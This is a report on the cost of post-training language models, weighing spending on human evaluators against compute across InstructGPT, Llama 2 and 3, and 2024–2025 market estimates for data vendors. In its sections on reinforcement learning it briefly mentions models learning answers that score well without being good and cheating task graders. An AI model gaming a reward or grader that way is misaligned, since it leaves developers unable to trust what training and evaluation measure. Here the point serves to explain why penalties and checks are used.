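# Human Evaluators and Compute as Limits on Scaling AI Post-Training

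## Where human judgement enters post-training and how its cost is counted

Post-training follows pre-training, the long first stage of a language model's development, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a Llama model from Meta the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida and the Gregorian calendar. A post-trained model gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

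In post-training, developers pay people to write example answers, compare the model's answers and set the criteria for a good answer. They also pay for the computing power to train the model on this material. This report uses "evaluator" for all of these people, whom the literature calls annotators, labellers or raters. Both costs have grown, and it is not obvious which one drives the rising cost of post-training.

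### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to work at two points in the process.

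The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were the answers the model should have given to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also wrote some of the prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely submitted anything like an instruction. Developers now need people much less for this work. Lambert judges that strong models write better answers at scale than most human writers can, except on the hardest reasoning problems.

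Next came preference pairs. The fine-tuned model produced several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranked them, which is easier than writing a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Dividing a labelling bill by the number of pairs therefore gives a much lower price per judgement than dividing it by the number of rankings. But the pairs from one ranking are closely related, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

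The reward model is a second model, trained to predict which answer an evaluator would prefer. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training minimises

loss = −average of log[ logistic( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ) ]

where y₊ is the answer that the evaluator preferred and y₋ the one ranked below it. The logistic function turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, so the loss falls as the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. Fitting it takes computing and no further human work. Afterwards the developer can score as many new answers as it likes without asking anyone.

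Reinforcement learning puts those scores to use. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (PPO, in this case) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β × log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce answers that score well and are not in fact good. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used at this stage carried no human labels at all.

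Evaluators are needed again, however, as the model changes, because preference data works best when the answers in it come from the current model or a closely related one. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the latest model and training a new reward model each time. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely use only one round.

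Some variants reduce either the computing or the human labour, but not both. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this omits both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It saves computing, but someone still has to supply the pairs. With AI feedback, a model picks the better answer instead of a human evaluator, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

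### Tasks with an automatic grader

A newer kind of reinforcement learning, which became popular with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, needs no preference pairs. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell training tasks, describe a task as a prompt together with a grader. The model makes many attempts (called rollouts), the grader scores each one, and training reinforces what the successful attempts did. The grader might run tests on code or compare a spreadsheet with a reference solution.

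Where no such check exists, the grader can be another model using a rubric. Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles, such as engaging language.

Here the developer pays people mostly before training starts. Experts write the prompt and the reference solution or rubric, and engineers build the simulated website or code repository the model will act in. A second expert may then attempt the task blind to check that it can be solved, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails. People also have to look for ways to cheat the grader, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Models can also draft rubrics, so a rubric may not have been written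 by a paid expert.

Once the task works, rollouts use only compute. The interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which indicates roughly how much machine time one piece of expert work can use.

### Why computing gets cheaper and judgement does not

Epoch AI, a research group, finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the hardware cost of a given computation falls by about a third each year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, in 2025 dollars, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

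This long-run trend is in the purchase price of chips, and rental prices can move very differently in a single year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 40% by spring 2026. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median listed price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the increase may come from better chips joining the newest group, because each median covers whatever providers listed that month. Still, "falling price" reliably describes only the cost of a given amount of computing work over several years.

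New generations of chips make computation cheaper, but nothing comparable lowers the cost of human judgement. An evaluator has to read the answers, think about them and sometimes look things up, and Lambert treats the cost of that labour as roughly constant while models get better and cheaper at similar work. Buyers also have to check what they receive. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a laboratory could be sure that its contractors were not just using language models themselves, and a founder said that managing experts and controlling quality was harder than finding them. The usual checks are to compare an evaluator's answers with ones that the designers wrote, or to have several evaluators judge the same item and see whether they agree, and both take more human time.

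willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, concludes that computing is a commodity, since everyone buys the same chips, and that data is not. The contrast is real but a little too neat. Lambert describes access to the best chips and access to good data vendors as the same kind of "who-you-know game", with vendors favouring large or prestigious customers. There is also a sense in which judgement scales very well: one reward model or one good task can serve a great many rollouts. What does not scale is the production of new judgements, which developers need each time the model improves or moves into a field that the old ones do not cover.

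### Two ways to count compute

Any comparison between the cost of people and the cost of computing depends on how much of the computing is counted. Final-run compute is the cost of only the computing that trained the released model. Research compute is the cost of all the computing a developer buys to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs used roughly a tenth to a quarter of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These are outside estimates with wide error bars. For post-training, Lambert says that working out a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

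Suppose a developer spends r times as much on human data as on final-run compute, and final runs make up a share s of its research compute spending. Human data then costs r × s times as much as research compute. If r is between 1 and 1/s, human data costs more than final-run compute but less than all research compute. Calculating 1/s from Denain and Wu's estimates of s gives a range of about 4 to about 10, so a developer could spend several times as much on evaluators as on its final runs and still spend more on research compute overall.

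Published comparisons of spending on human data and compute reach opposite conclusions. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, count only the marginal compute cost of final runs and find that human data costs more. Barber and Denain compare spending on reinforcement-learning environments with spending on research compute and conclude that compute costs far more. The comparisons also measure different human spending, since environments are only part of what data vendors sell, but the choice of compute total alone could explain the disagreement.

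Both compute totals are valid. Final-run compute is closer to what a competitor would pay to repeat a recipe it already knows, and research compute is closer to what the original developer paid to find it. But a comparison between human data and compute is misleading if the two are counted by different rules. Vendors' revenue includes payment for data that never made it into a released model, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth probably goes unused this way. Comparing that revenue with final-run compute counts the unused data but leaves out the failed experiments. Both compute totals also include pre-training, so they are too broad for a question about post-training alone.

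### The loaded cost of a judgement

The human side has its own version of this problem. Hourly pay is the easiest figure to find, and it leaves out much of what a developer spends to get one judgement that it can use. The loaded cost, c, puts the rest back:

c = (k/a) × [t × w × (1 + m) + F/N]

| Term | Meaning | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| t | hours per rating | working time |
| w | hourly pay | working time |
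| m | vendor's mark-up on pay | recruiting, vetting and management by the vendor |
| F | cost of recruiting and training one evaluator, where the mark-up does not cover it | recruiting, and vetting before work begins |
| N | ratings that the evaluator makes before leaving | retention |
| k | ratings per item | vetting by repetition |
| a | share of work accepted | vetting by rejection |

The term in square brackets is the cost of one rating. The evaluator's time costs t × w, and the vendor adds its mark-up. F is a one-off expense for each evaluator, so the formula divides it by N, the number of ratings that person makes before leaving. If most evaluators leave after a few days, N is small and the developer keeps paying to find and train new ones.

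The fraction in front converts the cost of a rating into the cost of a usable judgement. If a is the share of ratings that pass the checks, an item that needs k acceptable ratings requires k/a ratings in all. Halving a therefore doubles the whole cost, including recruiting. The accepted share also tends to change during a contract. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as six weeks of weekly batches, in which the buyer expects to discard more of the early work while both sides settle what they want.

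Developers cannot set these terms one at a time. Lower pay may save on w and cost more through a and N, if good evaluators leave. Stricter screening raises F in the hope of raising a. Write B for the square bracket, and suppose that screening adds ΔF to the cost of each evaluator and lifts the accepted share from a to a′. With everything else unchanged, the screening pays for itself when

a′/a > 1 + ΔF/(N × B)

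The larger N is, the easier this condition is to meet. Careful vetting is a better investment when people stay.

The right k also depends on what the evaluators are for. Coyne distinguishes pipelines in which evaluators stand in for the designers from pipelines in which they show what a wider population thinks. When evaluators stand in for the designers, a designer can treat disagreement as error, reject work that departs from the reference answers and collect fewer repeat ratings. When they represent a wider population, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn, so the developer needs many ratings per item and cannot reject people for being in the minority. This raises k, and a can no longer be used in the same way.

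The formula assumes that the developer pays for rejected work. If a vendor redoes that work at its own expense, *a* should be 1, and the mark-up will include the cost. The formula also leaves out the cost of the developer's own staff, who can have a lot of work to do. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote detailed instructions for each labelling task and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

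## InstructGPT and the Llama models: preference labels from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta published the number of human judgements behind InstructGPT and Llama 2, and some of the compute used. Those quantities are reliable, but neither company published what it paid, so every dollar figure from this period depends on an outsider's guess at a price.

### InstructGPT's screening and labels

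Ouyang and colleagues used four checks to select the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a mark of 6 for writing, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with contractors who did the work full-time.

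The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the test, to see whether the model pleased people who had not helped to train it. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made evaluators more consistent. OpenAI had designed the test to find people who shared the researchers' judgement and noticed harmful content. Agreement in this kind of work may also have a natural limit. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed only about 73% of the time.

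This much disagreement is a reason to have several people rate each item, but most comparisons had only one rater "for cost reasons" (k = 1 in the formula for loaded cost). Rating every item twice would have roughly doubled the bill.

The reward model's training set held 33,207 ranked prompts, and its validation set held another 17,887. OpenAI did not report the number of comparison pairs, but each ranking produced 6 to 36, so the training set held between about 199,000 and 1.2 million, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped. The training set for demonstrations held 12,725 examples, but the researchers made several examples from a single instruction by attaching different worked cases to it, so the contractors wrote fewer than 12,725 distinct pieces.

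Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two post-training runs together used 1.8% as much computing as pre-training. This figure excludes the experiments and the reward model, which had only 6 billion parameters because a small one saved a lot of computing. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, but they gave no dollar figure for the data.

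### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

A year later Meta bought labels on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and the final four made up 55% of the total. The batches grew because Meta took on more evaluators and experienced ones worked faster.

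An evaluator on Meta's project wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated the difference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Each judgement therefore produced one pair, whereas a ranking for InstructGPT produced at least six. Meta's dataset contained between 1.2 and 7 times as many pairs as InstructGPT's training set, but 43 times as many separate judgements. The number of judgements is a better measure of how much human work Meta bought.

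The work also became harder. The average example, meaning the conversation so far plus one answer, grew from 547 tokens (word fragments) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. As the model improved, its two answers were more often about equally good, so evaluators marked many more pairs as nearly tied. Such pairs are of little use to a reward model. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the evaluator's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when the difference was negligible.

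Meta had good reason to keep buying preference labels. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended, and Touvron and colleagues expected further labels to improve it. The chat model also kept changing, so they collected comparisons on its latest versions before each new round of tuning.

A fixed delivery schedule can leave a less prepared buyer with labels it cannot use, even when the evaluators do their work well. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls buying preference data at the AI company Hugging Face. His team had hoped that the later weeks of the contract would bring most of the improvement. But its training methods were not ready, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons between answers from models it had little confidence in.

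Meta vetted its evaluators with four tests:

- a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, which took 50 minutes
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, with a pass mark of 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
- 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, of which candidates had to match Meta's staff on more than 26
- written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, with an average mark above 4

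Content managers then reviewed the evaluators' work. They corrected small faults themselves and sent back anything that needed major changes. Touvron and colleagues add that the choice of vendor markedly affected how well the trained model performed. They do not say how many candidates failed or how much work the reviewers rejected, so the recruiting cost F and the accepted share *a* for Llama 2 are unknown.

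### Why demonstrations lost ground

InstructGPT's training data contained 2.6 rankings for every demonstration, while Llama 2's contained 51 comparisons. Meta's researchers had not planned this, and many of them preferred demonstrations when the project began.

For Llama 2, Meta's researchers first set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets because a few thousand careful ones from their own vendors gave better results. They stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. By then they had compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's answers were often as good. Paying people to write answers adds little if the model can already write them, so Meta moved its annotation effort to preferences. The sample was small and the researchers judged it themselves, but the decision did not depend on this comparison alone.

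Touvron and colleagues also made a more general argument. Evaluators vary widely in writing skill, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. It cannot write better than the most skilled of them. People are more consistent when they compare two answers, and they can recognise a better answer than they could have written. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model past its evaluators' writing ability. The team also found it cheaper and faster.

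For Llama 3, Meta kept the emphasis on preferences but changed the evaluators' task. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference labels and new demonstration data, some of it generated by the latest models. The paper also reports that prompts and answers were longer than for Llama 2, and that prompts became more complex as the model improved. For some items, evaluators edited the answer they had chosen, which restored part of the writing that Meta had cut from the demonstration stage. The edited answer ranked first, followed by the chosen and rejected answers.

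Preference labels also became less useful over time. Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation.

On Interconnects, Lambert reads Llama 3.1 as evidence that the market for human-written demonstrations was already shrinking among frontier developers. He cites Thomas Scialom, who led post-training at Meta and said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences. Lambert considers this an overstatement because developers still need people to write demonstrations to add abilities in new and difficult fields.

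### What the labels and the computing may have cost

Comparing the two inputs requires a price for each. In *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post in favour of AI feedback, Sarr (2025) puts a human comparison at $0.30 to $0.67. The lower price is for simple work by non-experts, and the upper one comes from an estimate in a research paper. Sarr prices an hour on one GPU, the type of chip used for training, at $2.50, or $0.75 for spare capacity. Meta is not known to have paid any of these prices. At Sarr's prices, all 1,418,091 comparisons would have cost between $425,000 and $950,000.

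Lambert's figure is much higher. He gives data costs of "$10 million-plus" for fine-tuning, but he doesn't tie the sum to Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or any other single model, and it covers more than preference data. His evidence is a vendor's list of unit prices, which he altered slightly to hide its origin, and he was unsure whether a unit meant one answer or a whole conversation. If Llama 2's comparisons alone had cost $10 million, each would have cost $7.05.

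A rough estimate of working time suggests that the true price per comparison was between Sarr's figures and $7.05. The two answers in a comparison averaged 234 tokens each, or around 350 words in total, and the evaluator also had to write a prompt. If this took three minutes, Sarr's prices would come to $6 to $13.40 an hour including the vendor's fee, which is low for people who had passed four tests. A price of $7.05 would come to $141 an hour, which is far too high for general evaluators, though it could include a good deal of vetting and rejected work. Sarr thinks such hidden costs can double or triple the direct expense, but tripling the upper price gives only about $2.

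Meta reported using 1,720,320 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips to pre-train the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and 3,311,616 for all four sizes. It disclosed much less about post-training. One step of reinforcement learning with PPO on the largest model took about 330 seconds, and a run lasted 200 to 400 steps, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours. Meta did not give the number of chips, so the last row of the table uses a guess of 1,000. All the costs and ratios in the table are calculated from the figures above.

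| Computing counted | GPU hours | Cost at $0.75 to $2.50 an hour | Labels ÷ computing, at $0.30 to $0.67 a label | Labels ÷ computing, at $10 million in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, all four sizes | 3,311,616 | $2.5m to $8.3m | 0.05 to 0.38 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Pre-training, largest model | 1,720,320 | $1.3m to $4.3m | 0.10 to 0.74 | 2.3 to 7.8 |
| One PPO run, largest model, on 1,000 chips | 18,000 to 37,000 | $14,000 to $92,000 | 4.6 to 69 | 109 to 727 |

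For the largest model's pre-training, the ratio varies by a factor of more than seven across Sarr's range of prices. With Lambert's figure included, it ranges from a tenth to almost eight, so the disclosed quantities are not enough to determine even which of the two inputs cost more.

The comparison with post-training compute looks clearer, since labels cost more than a PPO run at every price in the table. The reward model was also cheap to train. Sarr calculates from Meta's pre-training figures that each chip sustained about 136 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training a 70-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over all of Meta's comparisons would take about 1,950 GPU hours and cost less than $5,000.

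The result for InstructGPT is similar. Its two final runs would take about 11,500 hours on the same chips and cost at most $29,000. OpenAI's 51,094 rankings would have cost $34,000 at $0.67 each, the price of a single two-way comparison, and ranking up to nine answers surely costs more than comparing two. However, OpenAI may well have used older chips, which would have raised the computing bill.

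These figures still count only final runs. Llama 2 went through five versions of reinforcement learning, most of which relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt and then trains on the one that the reward model scores highest. Meta did not publish the computing used for this or for several months of experiments. Whether labels or computing cost more depends more on this unpublished computing than on the price of a label. If Meta's total was 10 times the PPO run in the table, the low end of Lambert's range for finding a recipe, labels at Sarr's prices cost between half and seven times as much as the computing. If it was 100 times, the high end, the computing cost more than the labels at all of Sarr's prices.

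Lambert thought that human data could still seem cheap next to GPU costs. His $10 million figure is consistent with this. Although it is large compared with the cost of pre-training Llama 2, it is small compared with the cost of a leading model, which could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024 according to *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024).

### Fewer published counts and more expert work

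Frontier developers no longer routinely publish counts like these. Touvron and colleagues complained in 2023 that the fine-tuning of closed models was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. The batch-by-batch table in their Llama 2 paper remains unusual, and later estimates of spending on people have had to start from data vendors' revenue.

Demand has also shifted toward more expert evaluators. Goldman reported in August 2024 that companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up Otherside AI, told her that the level required had risen within a couple of years from middle school to high school, then college, "and now expert". The head of a company building a training tool for dementia carers said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed specialists. These remarks come from small companies and may not reflect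 what the largest developers were paying.

They do fit what had happened to Llama 2's labels. Once general evaluators can no longer tell which of a model's two answers is better, the developer needs people who can, and they are expensive. Sarr assumes that a domain expert's comparison costs $5 to $50. At those prices, a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost $7 million to $71 million, more than pre-training the largest Llama 2 model at any GPU price in the table.

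## The estimate that human data cost three times as much as compute in 2024

Zhu and Kang estimated spending on human data from the 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies. They divided the companies' total revenue by the total cost of training six well-known models released that year, and found that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute. They conclude that human data is now the main marginal cost of training a frontier model, and that it will become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continues.

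### The two sums

The human side of the calculation includes Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, which recruit evaluators and sell their work to AI developers. The compute side covers the final training runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2, but not the cost of building data centres.

Scale and Surge account for most of the first sum. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale took in about $870 million in 2024. Vinn and Hu (2025) of Reuters give the same figure for Scale and more than $1 billion for Surge, based on unnamed sources. The two companies' revenues add up to about $1.9 billion. If Zhu and Kang used similar figures and the smaller vendors added little, a ratio of 3.1 means that the six final runs cost around $600 million, or $100 million each on average.

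Neither Surge nor Scale publishes accounts, and other estimates of their revenue differ. *Surge AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts Surge's revenue at $1.2 billion, but that figure is annualised from a recent month or quarter, which overstates the year's sales when a company is growing. Estimates for Scale differ more, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. That figure may have started as a forecast, since Scale missed its revenue target that year, according to Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. If the higher figure for Scale is right, the ratio of human data costs to compute costs rises from 3.1 to about 4.

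### Who paid the vendors, and for what

Some of this revenue came from work unrelated to language models. *Feeding the machine*, a feature for The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025), reports that Scale grew by labelling data for self-driving cars and e-commerce algorithms as well as chatbots. Scale also sells software applications and has government contracts. No public source breaks down its 2024 revenue by business.

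Human data would have cost less than the six final runs only if more than two-thirds of the vendors' revenue came from other work. According to Sacra, Surge sells mainly to about a dozen frontier laboratories, so most of its revenue probably belongs in the total. Even without Scale, Surge's revenue is about 1.7 times the implied cost of the runs.

A worse problem is that the two sums cover different companies. The total for human data includes payments from Google and Microsoft, which were among Surge's main customers, but the six models in the total for compute include none of theirs. The compute total also counts only one model per developer, although each developer trained others. Both omissions understate spending on compute. Zhu and Kang also understate spending on human data, because they leave out smaller vendors and any evaluators whom the developers employed directly. xAI, for instance,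 has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since it launched.

The dates also do not match, because the vendors' revenue is what customers paid during 2024, while the compute figure covers models released in 2024. OpenAI's most expensive run of that year was probably GPT-4.5, which is missing because it came out in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million to $500 million. GPT-4o, which Zhu and Kang did count, would have cost about $20 million to $90 million on Epoch's estimate of its computing, assuming $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 30% of their peak speed.

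Adding GPT-4.5 to the six runs lowers the ratio from 3.1 to a little under 2. The exact figure therefore depends heavily on which runs are counted, but human data probably did cost more than final runs in 2024.

### The 88-fold rise

Zhu and Kang also report that spending on labelling grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They warn that the 88-fold figure is largely due to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they do not expect such growth to continue.

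The 88-fold figure can't be the growth of the whole market. If the vendors took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, 88-fold growth would mean they took in only about $21 million in 2023. Scale alone must have earned far more than that, since investors valued it at nearly $14 billion in 2024. Mercor's growth added less than $100 million, or about 5%, to the total of nearly $2 billion. The figure makes sense only as some average of the companies' growth rates that gives a very small company much more weight than its share of sales.

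The 1.3-fold figure for compute seems to understate the trend. Zhu and Kang's sets are small, so including one cheap model or leaving out one expensive one can change their result substantially. Epoch AI studied 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release, and found that the cost of a final run grew 2.4-fold a year. Scale hoped to raise its revenue from $870 million to $2 billion in 2025, a 2.3-fold increase. If that is typical of the market, spending on human data and on final runs grew at about the same pace.

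Kang's broader argument does not depend on the 88-fold figure. He told Dzieza and Field that if AI laboratories were right about where the technology is heading, better models would need less human data, but the laboratories are buying more than ever, for increasingly specialised uses. This is a fair point about demand, but it doesn't establish that data is a bottleneck, because a developer may also buy more of something when it is useful and easy to get.

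### MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL

Zhu and Kang support their market estimate with two models whose developers disclosed both the amount of training data and the cost of compute. These cases are more relevant to post-training than the market totals because their figures are for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training examples | Assumed human cost | Compute cost | Ratio | Price per example at which the costs are equal |
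|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | about 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. SkyRL-SQL is a much smaller project that trained a model to turn questions into database queries and to correct its own mistakes over several attempts. The compute costs are based on the developers' disclosures, but the data price of about $100 per example in both cases is Zhu and Kang's own figure. They point out that even if this figure is ten times too high, the data would still cost about 3 times as much as the compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

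That test allows for an error in the price, but not for the possibility that nobody was paid for most of the examples. Zhu and Kang say that $100 is the cost of an example labelled by a person, "as opposed to being distilled from another model", and MiniMax did not say how much it had spent on labelling. If MiniMax paid $100 for each of 5,000 examples and got the other 135,000 from public collections or from models, the data cost no more than the compute.

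Developers do get training tasks this way. Kourabi and Patel describe how DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. They also describe SWE-rebench, a collection of 21,336 coding tasks that software assembled from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and the programmers' own tests were used for grading. At $100 per task, a calculation like Zhu and Kang's would count DeepSeek's tasks as about $2.5 million of human labour, although DeepSeek did not commission people to write them.

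Prices in China suggest $100 is a possible price but a poor estimate of the average. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about Chinese data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a full record of a complex piece of work. A second Huxiu article, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, by which point the pay was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of that order had careful labels, and the rest was padding.

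These records are not the same product as MiniMax's training examples, and both articles rely on unnamed people in the industry. Still, 140,000 examples would cost $31,000 to $62,000 at the subcontractors' rates and $21 million to $62 million at the rates for user behaviour. Zhu and Kang's ratio of 28 could therefore be anywhere from below 1 to above 100. The SkyRL-SQL comparison depends less on the assumed price, because even at $1 an example the data would cost more than $360. But such a small project is weak evidence of how a large developer spends its money.

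### Replacing final runs with research compute

The ratio of data cost to compute cost depends heavily on which compute is counted. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, according to figures Denain and Wu took from the documents it filed before selling shares in Hong Kong. A data bill of $14 million would be 28 times the $500,000 cost of training MiniMax-M1, but only about a tenth of the company's spending on research compute.

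The same thing happens with the market-wide ratio. The table below uses Denain and Wu's figures for three companies. Its last column multiplies each company's final-run share by 3.1 to get the cost of human data relative to research compute if Zhu and Kang's ratio applied to that company.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Human data ÷ research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
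| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% (about $500 million) | 0.30 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

In each case, human data goes from costing three times as much as compute to costing less. Human data would remain the larger expense only if final runs made up more than 32% of research compute.

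MiniMax's final-run share is high partly because of its video models. Denain and Wu's estimate for one of them, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, the share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound because they could not also remove those models' research costs. Z.ai's research figure covers only computing bought from other companies, not spending on its own machines, so its true final-run share may be lower.

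OpenAI's total needs more care because it is so much larger. Epoch built it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and arrived at a total of $5 billion. The total would be $6 billion if the cost was spread over three years, and $4 billion if it wasn't spread at all.

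The reversal holds under all of these choices. Even on the highest estimates above, Scale and Surge together sold $2.6 billion of work in 2024. If OpenAI had been their only customer, it would still have paid them less than $4 billion.

Zhu and Kang's ratio therefore applies only to the cost of repeating a known recipe, and it is too high even for that because vendors' revenue includes sales of data that was discarded. A leading developer spends less on human data than on compute.

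Excluding pre-training raises the ratio again. Kourabi and Patel think Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as its pre-training, while Epoch assumed between 1% and 30% for OpenAI's first reasoning models. At 5%, the ratio rises from 3.1 for the whole final run to about 65 for post-training alone.

But post-training also requires experiments. If these use 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, as Lambert suggests, the ratio of 65 falls to between 0.65 and 6.5. Human data could therefore cost less than post-training compute or several times as much. The amount of research compute that goes to post-training would settle the question, but no developer has published it.

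### How large the market became in 2025

Zhu and Kang's estimate stops at 2024. The most widely repeated figure for 2025 comes from Dzieza and Field, who reported in December that AI laboratories were spending more than $10 billion a year on training data, most of it from "five or so companies". They base this on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders, and say no good statistics exist. An Online Journalism Awards entry describing their article wrongly attaches the $10 billion to Mercor, whose annualised revenue had reached $500 million that September.

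The other common figure, $1 billion a year for each laboratory, comes from people with an interest in the market. According to *The Data Factory*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Labelbox chief executive Manu Sharma says that every Western frontier laboratory spends more than that on training data. In *Meta's bet on Scale & the new AI data paradigm*, Garg, an investor, gives "on the order of $1B" for each leading company.

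Five laboratories at $1 billion each come to $5 billion, half of what Dzieza and Field reported. The two figures are compatible if "more than $1 billion" means close to $2 billion. They may also differ in scope, since a total for training data could include licensed archives or staff the laboratories employ directly.

Vendors' revenue fits the lower figure better. Scale's own forecast of $2 billion, Sacra's figure of $1.2 billion for Surge, and annualised revenue of $500 million at Mercor, $150 million at Handshake and $100 million at micro1 add up to about $4 billion. This total is probably too high, because Scale lost customers after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and annualised figures for fast-growing companies exceed what they earned during the year. To reach $10 billion, the remaining vendors and the laboratories' own evaluators would have to account for another $6 billion, more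 than these five companies combined.

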